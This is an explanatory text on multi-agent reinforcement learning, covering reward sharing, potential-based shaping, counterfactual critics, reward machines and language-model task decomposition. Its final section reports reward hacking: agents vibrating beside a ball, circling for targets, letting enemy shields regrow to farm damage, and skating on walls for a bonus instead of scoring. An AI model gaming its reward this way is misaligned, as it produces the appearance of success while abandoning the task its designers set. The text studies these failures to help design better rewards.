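Another difficulty arises when a job needs two agents at once, as in some of Thakar and colleagues' observation tasks. Suppose two robots each choose between lifting a heavy rock and gathering pebbles. The rock earns the team 10, but only if both robots lift it. Each robot that gathers pebbles earns the team 2.

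| | Robot 2 at the rock | Robot 2 at the pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 at the rock | 10 | 2 |
| Robot 1 at the pebbles | 2 | 4 |

When both robots are at the pebbles, each has a difference reward of 4 − 2 = 2. A robot that goes to the rock alone would earn 2 − 2 = 0, so neither moves, and the team stays at 4 when it could have 10. A variant called D++ addresses this by calculating what the team would have scored with extra copies of the lone robot beside it, which gives the robot credit for arriving before its partner. D++ requires scoring even more hypothetical situations.

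Having both robots at the rock is a Nash equilibrium, and so is having both at the pebbles, because in each case neither robot can do better by changing its own policy alone. Difference rewards preserve both equilibria because each agent's options compare the same way as they do under the team reward.

### Rewarding progress without paying for loops

Difference rewards split credit between agents. They do nothing about a goal that comes hundreds of steps after the pass that made it possible. Adding progress rewards, known as reward shaping, can help with that, and potential-based shaping does so without tempting agents to collect them for their own sake. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

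F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

Without discounting (γ = 1), F is just the change in potential. An agent that wanders around and comes back to where it began has climbed exactly as much as it has descended, so the loop earns nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards from step 0 to step T add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential at the end of an episode to 0, what remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

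For the footballers of Yang and colleagues, Φ could be 0.1 when the team has the ball and 0 when it does not. Without discounting, F is then +0.1 for winning the ball and −0.1 for losing it, as in their reward, and a team that loses the ball and wins it back is no better off. Their separate reward for steals would still give the team something each time it repeated this cycle. But Yang and colleagues discounted by 0.99, so F should be −0.001 for each step the team keeps the ball (0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1), whereas their reward gave +0.001. The guarantee therefore does not cover their reward, although the difference is small because discounting limits what a team can gain by keeping the ball to about 0.1, compared with 1 for an immediate goal.

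Ng, Harada and Russell proved the guarantee for a single agent in 1999. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended a weaker form of it to several agents. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping does not change the ranking of an agent's own policies. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same with and without shaping, even if each agent has a different potential. However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

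In the rock and pebbles example, suppose the rock is so far away that early in training a robot finds its partner there only one time in ten. Going to the rock then earns the team 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 on average, and going to the pebbles earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, so both robots will probably settle for the pebbles. A potential that rises as a robot approaches the rock brings them there more often early in training, and once they meet there often enough, each does best to keep going there. A potential that rises towards the pebbles would make the poor result more likely without breaking the guarantee, which is only that shaping adds no new equilibria. Some of the existing equilibria may already be bad.

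Shaping needs no simulator or imaginary situations, but someone must know which states are promising. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice in Complex, Multi-Agent Systems* tested three pieces of such advice, including keeping a minimum distance from teammates and taking on particular roles, in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball. The advice could shorten learning and could also change the team's final performance, which the theory allows.

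Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) looked for a way to avoid needing such knowledge. One of their two proposals uses the counterfactual term of the difference reward as the potential, so the designer needs the counterfactual instead of a hand-written potential. The early proofs also assumed that a state's potential stays the same throughout training, a restriction that Devlin and Kudenko addressed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012).

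### Letting a network estimate each agent's credit

If nobody can compute the score of a team without one member, a neural network may be able to estimate it. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, does this with a centralised critic. The critic learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the return the team can expect after joint action a in state s. COMA then judges agent i's action by comparing it with the average over the actions that agent might have chosen:

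A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, a with agent i doing b).

In this formula, π_i(b) is the probability that the agent's present policy gives to action b.

In the three-site example, with robots 1 and 2 at A, the team scores 10 if robot 3 goes to A, 16 if it goes to B and 14 if it goes to C. If robot 3 currently picks each site a third of the time, the average score is 13.3. The credit for each choice is its score minus this average, which is +2.7 for B, +0.7 for C and −3.3 for A. Training therefore makes robot 3 more likely to choose B and less likely to choose A.

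Wolpert and Tumer had proposed almost the same comparison, called "aristocrat utility", but it had a flaw when agents used it as their reward. The average depends on the agent's own policy, so the reward changes as the agent learns. COMA avoids this problem by using the average only as a baseline in a policy-gradient update. The baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

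COMA therefore needs no second run of a simulator, but it does need centralised training and a set of actions small enough to average over. The accuracy of its credit is also limited by the accuracy of the critic, which must itself learn from the shared reward. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such methods struggle when the reward comes only at the end of a long episode.

QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, divides up an estimate of the team's value instead of giving each agent a separate reward. Each agent has a small network that scores its own actions from what it has observed. A mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, whereas the earlier value-decomposition networks simply added them up. Training adjusts all the networks together until the team estimate predicts the team's return. The mixing network is restricted so that raising an agent's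 score never lowers the team estimate. As a result, when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the joint action also has the highest team estimate, so the agents can act without consulting each other.

Because of this restriction, QMIX cannot accurately represent the rewards in the game with the rock. Going to the rock is better for the team if the partner is there (10 against 2) and worse if it is not (2 against 4). QMIX must use a single ranking of robot 1's two actions, without information about what robot 2 will do in the same step. No ranking fits both columns of the table, so the network's estimates will be wrong for at least one of them. Which one depends partly on the situations that occur most often in training. The problem is smaller if the robots can see each other approaching, because the scores can take that into account.

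### Dividing one final reward over agents and steps

TAR2, the method of Kapoor and colleagues, tackles agents and time together. It takes the single reward R at the end of an episode and gives agent i at step t the share

r_{i,t} = w_{i,t} × w_t × R.

The weights w_t add up to 1 over the steps of the episode, and at every step the weights w_{i,t} add up to 1 over the agents, so all the shares together add up to the original reward. Suppose a match ends with a reward of 1. If the step of the decisive pass has weight 0.3 and the passer has weight 0.8 at that step, the passer receives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for it.

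In TAR2, a neural network learns the weights from finished episodes. Its inputs are what every agent observed and did and how the episode ended, so the same pass can earn different credit depending on whether the match was won or lost. The network is also trained to predict the agents' actions, which made learning faster and steadier. Unlike a difference reward, TAR2 doesn't need a formula for the team's score or imagined matches, but it does need many complete episodes.

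Kapoor and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios of a football simulator and three of a simplified combat game. In all six, teams reached higher returns with it than with the other redistribution methods tested, one of which spread the reward evenly. In football, their returns matched or exceeded those of teams that received hand-designed rewards at every step. Kapoor and colleagues chose not to report how often the teams won.

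They also claim that TAR2 never changes which policies are best, because the added shares are a form of potential-based shaping. The argument as written does not establish this, because a potential must depend on the state alone, and the one they use depends on the outcome of the whole episode and on weights that the agent's own behaviour can affect. The terms in between still cancel, but they leave the agent's total share of R, which can differ between policies.

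Because the proof adds an agent's shares to the team reward, an agent can prefer a style of play that wins less often. Suppose one style wins 90% of matches and gives the agent a total share of 0.2 per win, while another wins 80% and gives it 0.5. The agent expects 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 from the first style and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20 from the second, so it prefers the second. Nothing in the experiments suggests that this happened, and their results are a reason to try the method, but the team's actual results still need checking despite the proof.

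### Blending an agent's own reward with the team's

A much simpler approach is to mix the two kinds of reward. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, the system that in 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game with five players a side. Each player controls a character called a hero. A hero's own reward, ρ_i, came mostly from figures that human players also watch, such as wealth, kills and deaths. The hero then learned from

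r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the average of the five heroes' own rewards and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called "team spirit". At τ = 0, a hero gains nothing from a teammate's success. At τ = 0.5, one point that it earns itself is worth 0.6 to it and one point that a teammate earns is worth 0.1. At τ = 1, both are worth 0.2. (OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that the two sides could not both profit from the same situation.)

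In its 2018 account of the system, OpenAI described raising τ from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, a hero learns basic fighting and gathering from a reward that responds mainly to its own actions. Later, the reward shifts towards the whole team's gains, which increases factoredness but reduces learnability.

Blending needs no counterfactual, but the individual rewards must add up to something the team wants. They don't in the three-site example if each robot's own reward is the value of its site. The average reward is then (10 + 10 + 6)/3 = 8.7. When robot 3 leaves B for A, the average rises to 10 while the team's true score, G, falls from 16 to 10. Even full team spirit would reward this move, because the average counts site A once for each robot there. Blending each robot's own reward with G works better. Robot 3 then prefers to stay at B once the weight on G exceeds 0.4, and robot 1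 prefers to go to C once it exceeds 0.6.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a case in which agents did better with less than the full sharing that OpenAI's schedule ended with. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its small team's average reward and everyone's average reward. Radke and colleagues tried 21 mixtures in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, which earns nothing. Six agents played, in three teams of two.

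Agents rewarded only for their own apples did worst. When all six agents shared rewards fully, the average reward per episode was 230. Putting a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward and 0.8 on everyone's raised it 33%, to 306. Mixtures that put most of the weight on the agent's team of two did about as well, with 0.2 on the agent's own reward and 0.8 on its team's giving 299.

The agents' roles help explain the gap. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. With a little self-interest, two cleaned and four picked. Under full sharing, an apple is worth 1/6 to every agent, whoever eats it, so an agent that cleans already earns as much as one that picks and has little incentive to learn picking. With the 0.2 and 0.8 mixture, an apple is worth 0.33 to the agent that eats it and 0.13 to each of the others. That difference was enough to get two more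 agents to pick apples, while the shared reward was still enough to keep the other two cleaning.

Under full sharing, a population that picks more apples still earns more, so the better division of labour would have earned these agents a higher reward. They failed to find it. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment was the obstacle, and that it gets harder as more agents share a reward.

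Their other game supports that reading. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 agents met in pairs and chose whether to give up some of their own reward to help the other. Full sharing was the upper bound on performance, because the group does best when every agent chooses the same simple action, and no one has to work out how to divide the labour. When helpers gave up little reward, agents that shared rewards only within their team of five also learned to help almost everyone.

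Radke and colleagues gave every agent the same weights and kept them fixed throughout training. Their results therefore don't show whether the better division of labour in Cleanup would have survived a schedule like OpenAI's, which starts with self-interest and ends with full sharing. Under such a schedule, the extra pickers might have gone back to cleaning the river.

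## Dividing the team's goal into subtasks

The agents in Cleanup never found the better split between cleaning and picking under full reward sharing. A designer who already knows a good division of labour can write it down so that the agents don't have to search for it. The designer divides the team's goal into subtasks, each for one agent or a few, and sets a rule for who does which and when. This also helps with credit assignment, because an agent can earn a reward for finishing its own subtask even when a teammate fails.

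### What a decomposition has to get right

Suppose a designer divides the footballers' goal of scoring among the three players. Together, the subtasks have to cover everything the team must do to score. If they are "win the ball", "get free near the opponents' goal" and "guard our own goal", all three players can do their jobs perfectly and the team will still never score, because no player has been given the task of passing.

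Each player must also be able to tell from its own observations whether its subtask is done and whether the next one can start. For example, a forward who should run as soon as a teammate wins the ball has to know when the teammate has won it. In the simulator of Yang and colleagues, the forward always knows because every player sees everything. On a real pitch, where opponents can block its view, it may run too early or keep waiting.

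The order of the subtasks and the points where they meet also matter. A pass, for example, needs a receiver who arrives in time. If one player is rewarded for passing and another for reaching the penalty area, both can earn their rewards while the ball rolls out of play.

Even with all this in place, a player may get the wrong role. If the player nearest the opponents' goal has to defend, it must run the length of the pitch while the opponents attack.

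A team can assign skills to its players wrongly in many ways. Three players with four skills have 4³ = 64 joint choices each time they pick, and with eight skills they have 8³ = 512. Forbidding players from picking the same skill as a teammate cuts these numbers to 24 and 336. A full match has 50 such choices, so without that rule even four skills allow 64^50, or about 10^90, different sequences.

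### Reward machines

A designer who wants to check a decomposition before training needs a precise description of the task. A reward machine provides one. It is a small automaton, meaning a list of stages with rules for moving between them, and it pays a reward on certain moves. Here is one for scoring a goal:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents have the ball | A defender wins it | Our defender has the ball | 0 |
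| Our defender has the ball | The forward receives a pass | Our forward has the ball | 0 |
| Our defender or forward has the ball | Opponents win it | Opponents have the ball | 0 |
| Our forward has the ball | Goal | Finished | 1 |

A defender that steals the ball, loses it and steals it again just moves back and forth between the first two stages and earns no reward. The machine also serves as a memory of the current stage. The right behaviour at a given position on the pitch depends on the stage, so the learning algorithm keeps a separate set of action values for each one.

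*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to split a machine like this among the members of a team. In its main example, three robots share a grid and robot 1 has to reach a goal square. Coloured regions block the way until a robot presses the button of the same colour. Robot 1 presses the yellow button, which lets robot 2 through to the green button. Robot 2 presses that, which lets robot 3 through. Robots 2 and 3 must then stand on the red button together to open robot 1's way to the goal.

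The designer gives each robot a list of the events it will know about. Robot 1's list contains yellow pressed, red pressed and goal reached. An algorithm then derives robot 1's own machine by merging any stages linked by an event missing from the list. It continues merging until each listed event leads from a merged stage to only one other. This merges the five stages between yellow and red into one, so robot 1 only has to press yellow, wait for red, and go to the goal.

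### When the parts guarantee the whole

To test the split, the designer recombines the individual machines into one, called their parallel composition. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines this for two machines: each stage of the combined machine pairs one stage from each original machine, and the combined task is complete only when both individual tasks are. An event that several agents share must move all of their machines at once or none of them.

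Neary and colleagues require the combined machine to be bisimilar to the original team machine, which means that each can match every move and every reward of the other. Write R for the team machine, R_i for agent i's machine, ξ for a sequence of events and P_i(ξ) for the events in ξ that are on agent i's list. If every event is on at least one list and the machines are bisimilar, then

R(ξ) = 1 if and only if R_i(P_i(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

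So the team has completed its task exactly when every agent has completed its own.

This test catches errors in the order of events. Suppose a defender must win the ball before the forward enters the penalty area, and each player's list contains only its own event. The defender's machine requires "ball won" and the forward's requires "area entered". Together they accept the two events in either order, but the team machine accepts only one, so the split fails. Adding "ball won" to the forward's list fixes this, because the forward's machine can then require "ball won" before "area entered". Neary and colleagues recommend giving the agents more information whenever the test fails, then checking again. A standard algorithm can run the test.

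A second condition is that each agent must be able to judge from its own situation whether an event on its list could be happening, and agents that share an event must confirm it with one another before moving on. If the designer leaves "yellow pressed" off robot 1's list but keeps it on robot 2's, the combined machine still requires the yellow button before the green one, so it passes the comparison with the team machine. But robot 1 has no reason to press yellow, and robot 2 can neither press it nor tell from its own position whether anyone has, so the team would wait forever.

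The guarantee covers what happens if every agent succeeds. For agents that sometimes fail, Neary and colleagues give bounds. If agent i completes its part with probability V_i when the team plays together, and there is no discounting, the team's probability V satisfies

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

If three agents each succeed 90% of the time, their team succeeds between 70% and 90% of the time. With ten such agents, the lower bound falls to zero.

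### Training each agent alone

Since robot 1's machine refers to its teammates only through shared events, robot 1 can practise without them. Neary and colleagues trained each agent alone. Whenever an agent reached a point where it needed a teammate, such as the red button, the simulator signalled with probability 0.3 per step that the teammates had done their part. Training alone avoids the problem of learning among teammates whose behaviour keeps changing, but it is optimistic because the simulated teammates always do their part eventually, after about three steps on average.

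They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids, with the buttons task and with a rendezvous task in which all agents must meet before going to separate goals. With two agents, it learned the rendezvous more than ten times faster than one central learner controlling both. A hierarchical method, in which each agent learned to choose among hand-defined options such as "go to the yellow button", did slightly better. They used the central learner only in the two-agent test because a policy for three agents would have required storing about two billion values. With ten agents, those with their own machines learned the rendezvous quickly, while neither the hierarchical method nor ordinary independent learners solved it within the training allowed. In the buttons task, the policies of the agents with their own machines finished 20 steps sooner than those of the hierarchical method.

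All of this relies on the strong assumption that each agent's movements depend only on its own actions. That holds for the robots on these grids, which never collide, but the assumption fails in football, where players often collide and a defender can't learn to defend by practising only on an empty pitch.

### Several valid splits of unequal quality

A split can pass the test and still be a poor one. In the buttons task, each of the eight events must go on at least one of three lists, so there are 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) possible splits. Most will be invalid, but usually more than one will pass, and the test does not show which agent is best placed to do each part.

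Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, illustrate this with a task called Repairs. Any two of three robots must first meet at headquarters, which sends out a ready signal. After that, the robots must visit a red station and a yellow one, in either order. Several splits fit this description:

| Who meets at headquarters | Who visits the stations | Quality |
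|---|---|---|
| Robots 1 and 2 | Robot 2 visits yellow, then red | Works, but one robot makes both visits after the meeting |
| Robots 2 and 3 | Robot 1 visits both | Plausible, but again there is no sharing of the visits |
| Robots 1 and 3 | Robot 2 visits yellow, robot 3 visits red | More efficient than the first split, if robot 2 then gets out of the way |

The last condition is needed because only one robot at a time may enter a hazardous region. The robots do not know about this region in advance, so the reward machine cannot include it. Suppose robot 3 must visit yellow and robot 2 must visit red. Once robot 3 enters the region and reaches its station, it has finished its subtask and has no reason to leave, so robot 2 cannot get in. The team is stuck even though the split is formally valid.

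### Learning which split to use

Shah and colleagues' method, LOTaD, uses trial and error to find out which split works best. Before training, an existing algorithm lists the valid splits and gives higher scores to those with short event lists of similar length. LOTaD keeps the ten highest-scoring splits. At the start of each episode, it selects one of them, the robots attempt their subtasks, and it records how much reward each subtask earned. Over many episodes, it selects the more successful splits more often.

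A split that fails early may fail only because the robots have not yet learned its subtasks. LOTaD therefore selects by an upper confidence bound, a rule that adds a bonus to the score of any option it has rarely tried. In the rule's usual form, an option's score is

average reward + β × √(ln T / n),

where T is the number of episodes so far and n is how many of them used this option. Take β = 0.5, the value in these experiments, and suppose that after 100 episodes split A has had 80 tries with an average reward of 0.6, and split B five tries with an average of 0.4. A scores 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88, so B gets another chance. As B's tries add up, its bonus shrinks, and it keeps being selected only if its results improve.

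Shah and colleagues describe the reward part of the score as a running sum in which rewards count for less as they age, because recent ones better reflect the current policy. But they list a decay rate of 1 for every environment, which would mean that old rewards never fade and the sum grows with every successful try. If the code works that way, a split that happens to be tried often early on has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

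All the robots share one neural network. Its inputs are the robot's own observation, the current split, the robot's stage in its subtask and, for cases like the hazardous region, the stage of the overall task. Sharing the network makes trying a bad split less wasteful, because a robot that only had to reach headquarters under one split can use that skill under another. Each robot also earns a small reward when the whole task is complete, so a robot that has finished at the yellow station still gains by leaving.

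Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD in five environments: Repairs, two button tasks and two kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare soup together. They compared it with committing to a top-scoring split before training and with giving every agent the whole task. LOTaD did best in all five, and giving every agent the whole task did worst. Committing in advance gave erratic results because many splits tied for the top score and the choice among them was arbitrary.

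The comparison slightly favors LOTaD because its curves show the best reward among its ten candidates at each point, which will be high partly by luck. The test without the overall stage is more informative. Without that stage, the robots largely failed at Repairs and learned more slowly and less steadily in a cramped kitchen where one cook can block another. Removing it made no significant difference in the three environments where agents do not get in each other's way.

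Having very few or very many candidate splits made learning harder in one of the button tasks, because a small set may contain no good split and a large one takes too long to explore. Someone still has to write the reward machine, and in Repairs and one button task the designers also specified which events each robot must or must not have on its list. Another drawback is that the global view requires every robot to know about every event, wherever it happens.

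### Practising in small groups

Reward machines suit tasks with clear events. In football, it is easier to describe a drill than to list the events that make up good defending. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) starts from drills supplied by an expert. Attackers and defenders practise their own skills in separate groups until each group stops improving. The researchers then copy the trained networks into a single team and continue training in the full game, where the defenders can learn, for example, to pass to the attackers.

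They first tried this with a standard learning algorithm in three environments, comparing the drilled teams with teams that trained on the full task from the start. The learning curves include the steps spent in the drills. In a two-dimensional football simulator with a reward only for goals scored and conceded, the drilled teams needed many fewer steps than the others. The researchers lacked the computing power to tune QMIX, one of the rival methods, for this game, which may have widened the gap. In an Overcooked kitchen, two of the three rival methods learned nothing in any of their 16 runs. The drilled teams did learn, but not as well as QMIX. In Chainball, the drilled teams outscored all the rivals but fell short of the best possible score.

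Fosong and colleagues traced the disappointing results to two problems, one in each of the weaker games.

Chainball is a simplified football match in which the ball has 11 possible positions on a line and four players each choose one of four actions. In most positions, only one of the 256 joint actions moves the ball forward with probability 0.8, and the rest do so with probability 0.5 at most. When the drilled groups came together, each player was still exploring, and its random actions spoiled joint actions that needed precision from all four players. Teams therefore drifted towards safer joint actions. In the position nearest the opponents' goal, the team's most likely joint action was not the best one in 54% of 48 runs. In 58% of those cases, no player could have improved the result by changing only its own action. The rock-and-pebbles problem had recurred between groups that had each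 learned their own part correctly.

In the kitchen task, the cooks forgot skills they had learned in their drills. The full recipe begins with one cook passing a tomato to the other, which neither drill had taught, and the cooks get no reward until they discover this. The learning algorithm also gives a small bonus for varied behaviour to encourage exploration. With no other reward, this bonus gradually pushes both cooks back towards random actions, so they may forget how to chop the tomato before they learn to pass it. Fosong and colleagues confirmed the forgetting by returning the cooks to their old drills at intervals during the full task, where their performance had dropped.

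Their remedy, MEDoE, adds a classifier for each agent that estimates whether the current situation resembles the agent's own drill. When the ball is near its own goal, a defender counts as an expert, so it explores less and receives a larger penalty for departing from what it learned in the drill. When the ball is at the other end, it explores more and is freer to change. The setting that controls the randomness of its actions ranges from 0.5 for a clear expert to 2 for a clear novice.

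MEDoE solved Chainball and the kitchen task in many fewer steps than all the other methods. In the football simulator it did no better than simple drills, and the extra randomness did harm, probably because a player that keeps changing direction cannot run in a straight line. Retaining the drilled skills also mattered less there than one might expect, because a team could do well if one player learned to dribble past the opponents and score while the others did the little defending that was needed. The trained team hardly needed the expert's division of the game into attack and defence.

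### Asking a language model for the subtasks

In each of these methods, a person specifies how the task breaks up, using event lists, a reward machine or drills. Other methods let skills emerge during training. Fosong and colleagues suggest getting this knowledge from language models instead, since they are trained on a great deal of human writing about how to do things. They point to SAMA, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and described by Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) in *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

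SAMA needs a description of the task in words, and GPT-4 writes that too. It goes through the source text of research papers about the game, keeps the relevant paragraphs and condenses them into a manual. It also translates the game's internal state into sentences such as "there is one onion on the shared bar". Planning then takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the objects that matter, such as onions, plates and the serving counter, and proposes the next goal, for instance making soup.
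2. It splits that goal into as many subgoals as there are agents.
3. It assigns one subgoal to each agent, given where everyone is and what they are holding.

Li and colleagues use a separate policy, rather than GPT-4, to move the cooks. They train it in advance on a large collection of subgoals. GPT-4 also writes the reward for each subgoal, a short program that returns 1 if the subgoal is complete and 0 if not.

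The same programs check the plan during play. If an agent fails at its subgoal, GPT-4 has to determine whether the fault lay in the split or in the assignment, and then redo that step. In one kitchen, a wall separates the onions on the left from the pots on the right, with a shared bar between them. If the split is "one cook brings an onion to the bar, the other carries an onion from the bar to the pot", the second cook cannot begin, because the bar is empty at the start. A better second subgoal is to go to the bar and wait. This correction restores the order that a reward machine would have imposed from the beginning, but it happens only after a failure.

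### How well the written subgoals worked

In five Overcooked kitchens, SAMA performed nearly as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better, with between a tenth and a fifth of the training data. Other methods that generate subgoals automatically, without a language model, did poorly. In MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each of two agents commands half an army, SAMA won nearly as often as a system that received ideal instructions. But SAMA's agents started with that system's trained policy, so the result is evidence about SAMA's planning, not about how well its agents learn to fight.

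The way Li and colleagues count attempts also favors SAMA. To correct a failed plan, they reset the game and replay the earlier subgoals up to the point of failure, which would not be possible for a warehouse robot that has dropped a parcel. They allow up to three of these correction attempts and leave them out of the performance figures. Performance was markedly worse without any correction, and in most cases one attempt was not enough for a large gain.

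Some errors came from the planner. GPT-3.5 did far worse in this role than GPT-4. Planning the whole sequence of goals at the start did worse than planning one goal at a time, since a long plan offers more chances for a mistake. When Li and colleagues skipped the step that lists the relevant objects, the number of subgoals grew, the policy had a harder time learning them, and performance fell considerably.

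The programs that check the subgoals can also be wrong. For "place one onion on the crafting table", the published program returns 1 if the ingredient is permitted and the pot is not full. It does not compare the number of onions before and after, so it can report success when nobody has done anything, unless other code runs it only when a cook adds an onion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model had difficulty with this kind of comparison. Agents trained with the model's programs were slightly weaker than those trained with hand-written programs in Overcooked and equally good in MiniRTS, where the programs only had to recognise a newly built unit.

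It is hard to say how much of the knowledge came from the model. People wrote the papers behind the manual, and the prompts contain worked examples for each game. For MiniRTS, the prompts also list the permitted subgoals, and the planner knows which units the enemy has. The human contribution also contained at least one error. The instructions limit each side to six units of a kind, but one worked example recommends adding four spearmen to an existing three, for a total of seven.

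SAMA failed completely in a version of FrozenLake where two agents must each reach a target without falling through holes in the ice. The other planners based on language models failed too. Each agent knows only its own coordinates and its partner's, and general knowledge doesn't help a model guess where the holes are. A more capable model given the same information would have the same difficulty, unless it could explore and remember what it found.

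SAMA's checking also has a gap, because it reconsiders a plan only when an agent fails at its subgoal. If every agent succeeds but the subgoals do not add up to the goal, as with the footballers who never pass, the best hope is that the next round of planning detects the lack of progress. Neary and colleagues' test is designed to find this fault before any training. A language model could draft the event lists and the test could then accept or reject them, though neither paper tries this combination.

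### From prompted splits to trained ones

SAMA's planner, GPT-4, can avoid a plan that has just failed, but the model itself is never updated. Work from 2025 and 2026 makes dividing the task part of training. Shah and colleagues do this for reward machines, and the Kimi orchestrator does it for language models.

An orchestrator that learns only from outcomes faces the same difficulties as agents trained on a team reward. When the team fails, it has to work out whether it divided the task badly or a sub-agent did its part badly.

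Jha and colleagues did not divide the team's goal into subtasks. Their number-pooling teams did not need subtasks because every agent had the same job. In the maze, where agents had to spread out, the agents began by imitating scripted explorers.

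## How hand-written skill rewards go wrong

Once a designer has divided up the team's goal, each part needs a reward that an agent can learn from, and the designer often writes it by hand. An agent may then find a way to raise that reward without helping the team. Such failures follow five main patterns:

| What goes wrong | A reward that invites it | Can it happen to a lone agent? |
|---|---|---|
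| Repeating a small event pays more than reaching the goal | A bonus for each touch of the ball | Yes |
| An agent collects the reward for a means and never goes on to the end | A bonus for having the ball | Yes |
| Two agents collect together what neither could collect alone | A bonus for each pass | No |
| Teammates compete for the same credited event | A bonus for whoever makes the steal | No |
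| Every agent picks the same skill | A bonus for each player that nears the ball | No |

### Repeating a small event

A well-known example comes from the 1999 paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved the guarantee for potential-based shaping. A simulated footballer was rewarded for touching the ball, so it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) still include this example. They also describe a bicycle that is rewarded for staying upright and may ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall.

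Ng and colleagues got the football story from David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a team for RoboCup, a football competition for robots and programs. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), their account of that team, does not mention the vibrating player, and the scoring it describes would have prevented the vibrating. They bred teams of eleven small programs by genetic programming, which keeps the better teams, recombines and mutates their code, and repeats. Getting near the ball counted for at most about a thousandth of a point, kicking it for at most a hundredth, and a goal for a whole point. Winning the match counted for more than all the goals a team was likely to score. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones together, so no amount of kicking could make up for a missed goal. The team ranked in the middle of the teams at RoboCup-98, with a win, a draw and a loss.

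Without such a cap, a small bonus is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent can collect a bonus b now and again every k steps, for as long as it likes. Its return is

V = b + bγ^k + bγ^(2k) + …

Multiplying V by γ^k gives the same sum without its first term. So V − γ^k V = b, and

V = b / (1 − γ^k).

If the agent earns a bonus of b = 0.1 every k = 5 steps and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, the value V of repeating the event forever is 0.1/0.049, or about 2.04. That is about twice the value of immediately scoring a goal worth 1. Limiting the match to 500 steps lowers V by less than 1%. Repeating the event is worth more than an immediate goal if the agent can do it at least every ten steps. If the goal is 50 steps away, it is worth only 0.61 now, and repeating the event is worth more at intervals of up to 17 steps.

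A smaller discount factor does not reliably help. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only 0.24, well below the value of reaching the goal immediately, but a goal 50 steps away is worth only 0.005.

The comparison also assumes that a goal ends the match and with it the supply of bonuses. If play continues, the agent can score repeatedly too, and what matters is roughly the reward per step. The loop earns 0.1/5 = 0.02 per step. A team that scores every 40 steps earns 0.025 and has no reason to loop, while one that needs 60 steps per goal earns 0.017 and does. The same reward can therefore suit a skilled team and ruin a beginner. (Potential-based shaping, as Wiewiora (2003) notes, rules out such loops.)

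The same problems can occur with a single agent. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

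A team can do the same thing. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover and damaged them again. This works only if every agent holds back, because a single agent that destroys the enemy ends the reward for the rest.

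Of the twelve cases in their chapter on reward hacking, four involve several agents that learn by reinforcement, and only this one depends on a reward for intermediate progress. Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen.

### Roller Champions

A better-documented case comes from the games company Ubisoft. In its game Roller Champions, two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team opens the goal for itself alone by carrying the ball through a series of checkpoints in order. It can make the goal worth more points by going around again before shooting, but it loses its progress if the other team takes the ball.

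In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) gave agents a reward of 2 for each point scored and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint passed. Every team member received the same reward.

They also tried rewarding the agents for passing to one another and for skating on the arena's walls. For wall skating, the player with the ball earned up to 0.003, depending on how high on the wall it was. In both experiments, the agents quickly unlearned scoring and collected the new reward instead. The training on wall skating was a success by the usual measure, because the agents' reward went up, even though they had stopped playing the game.

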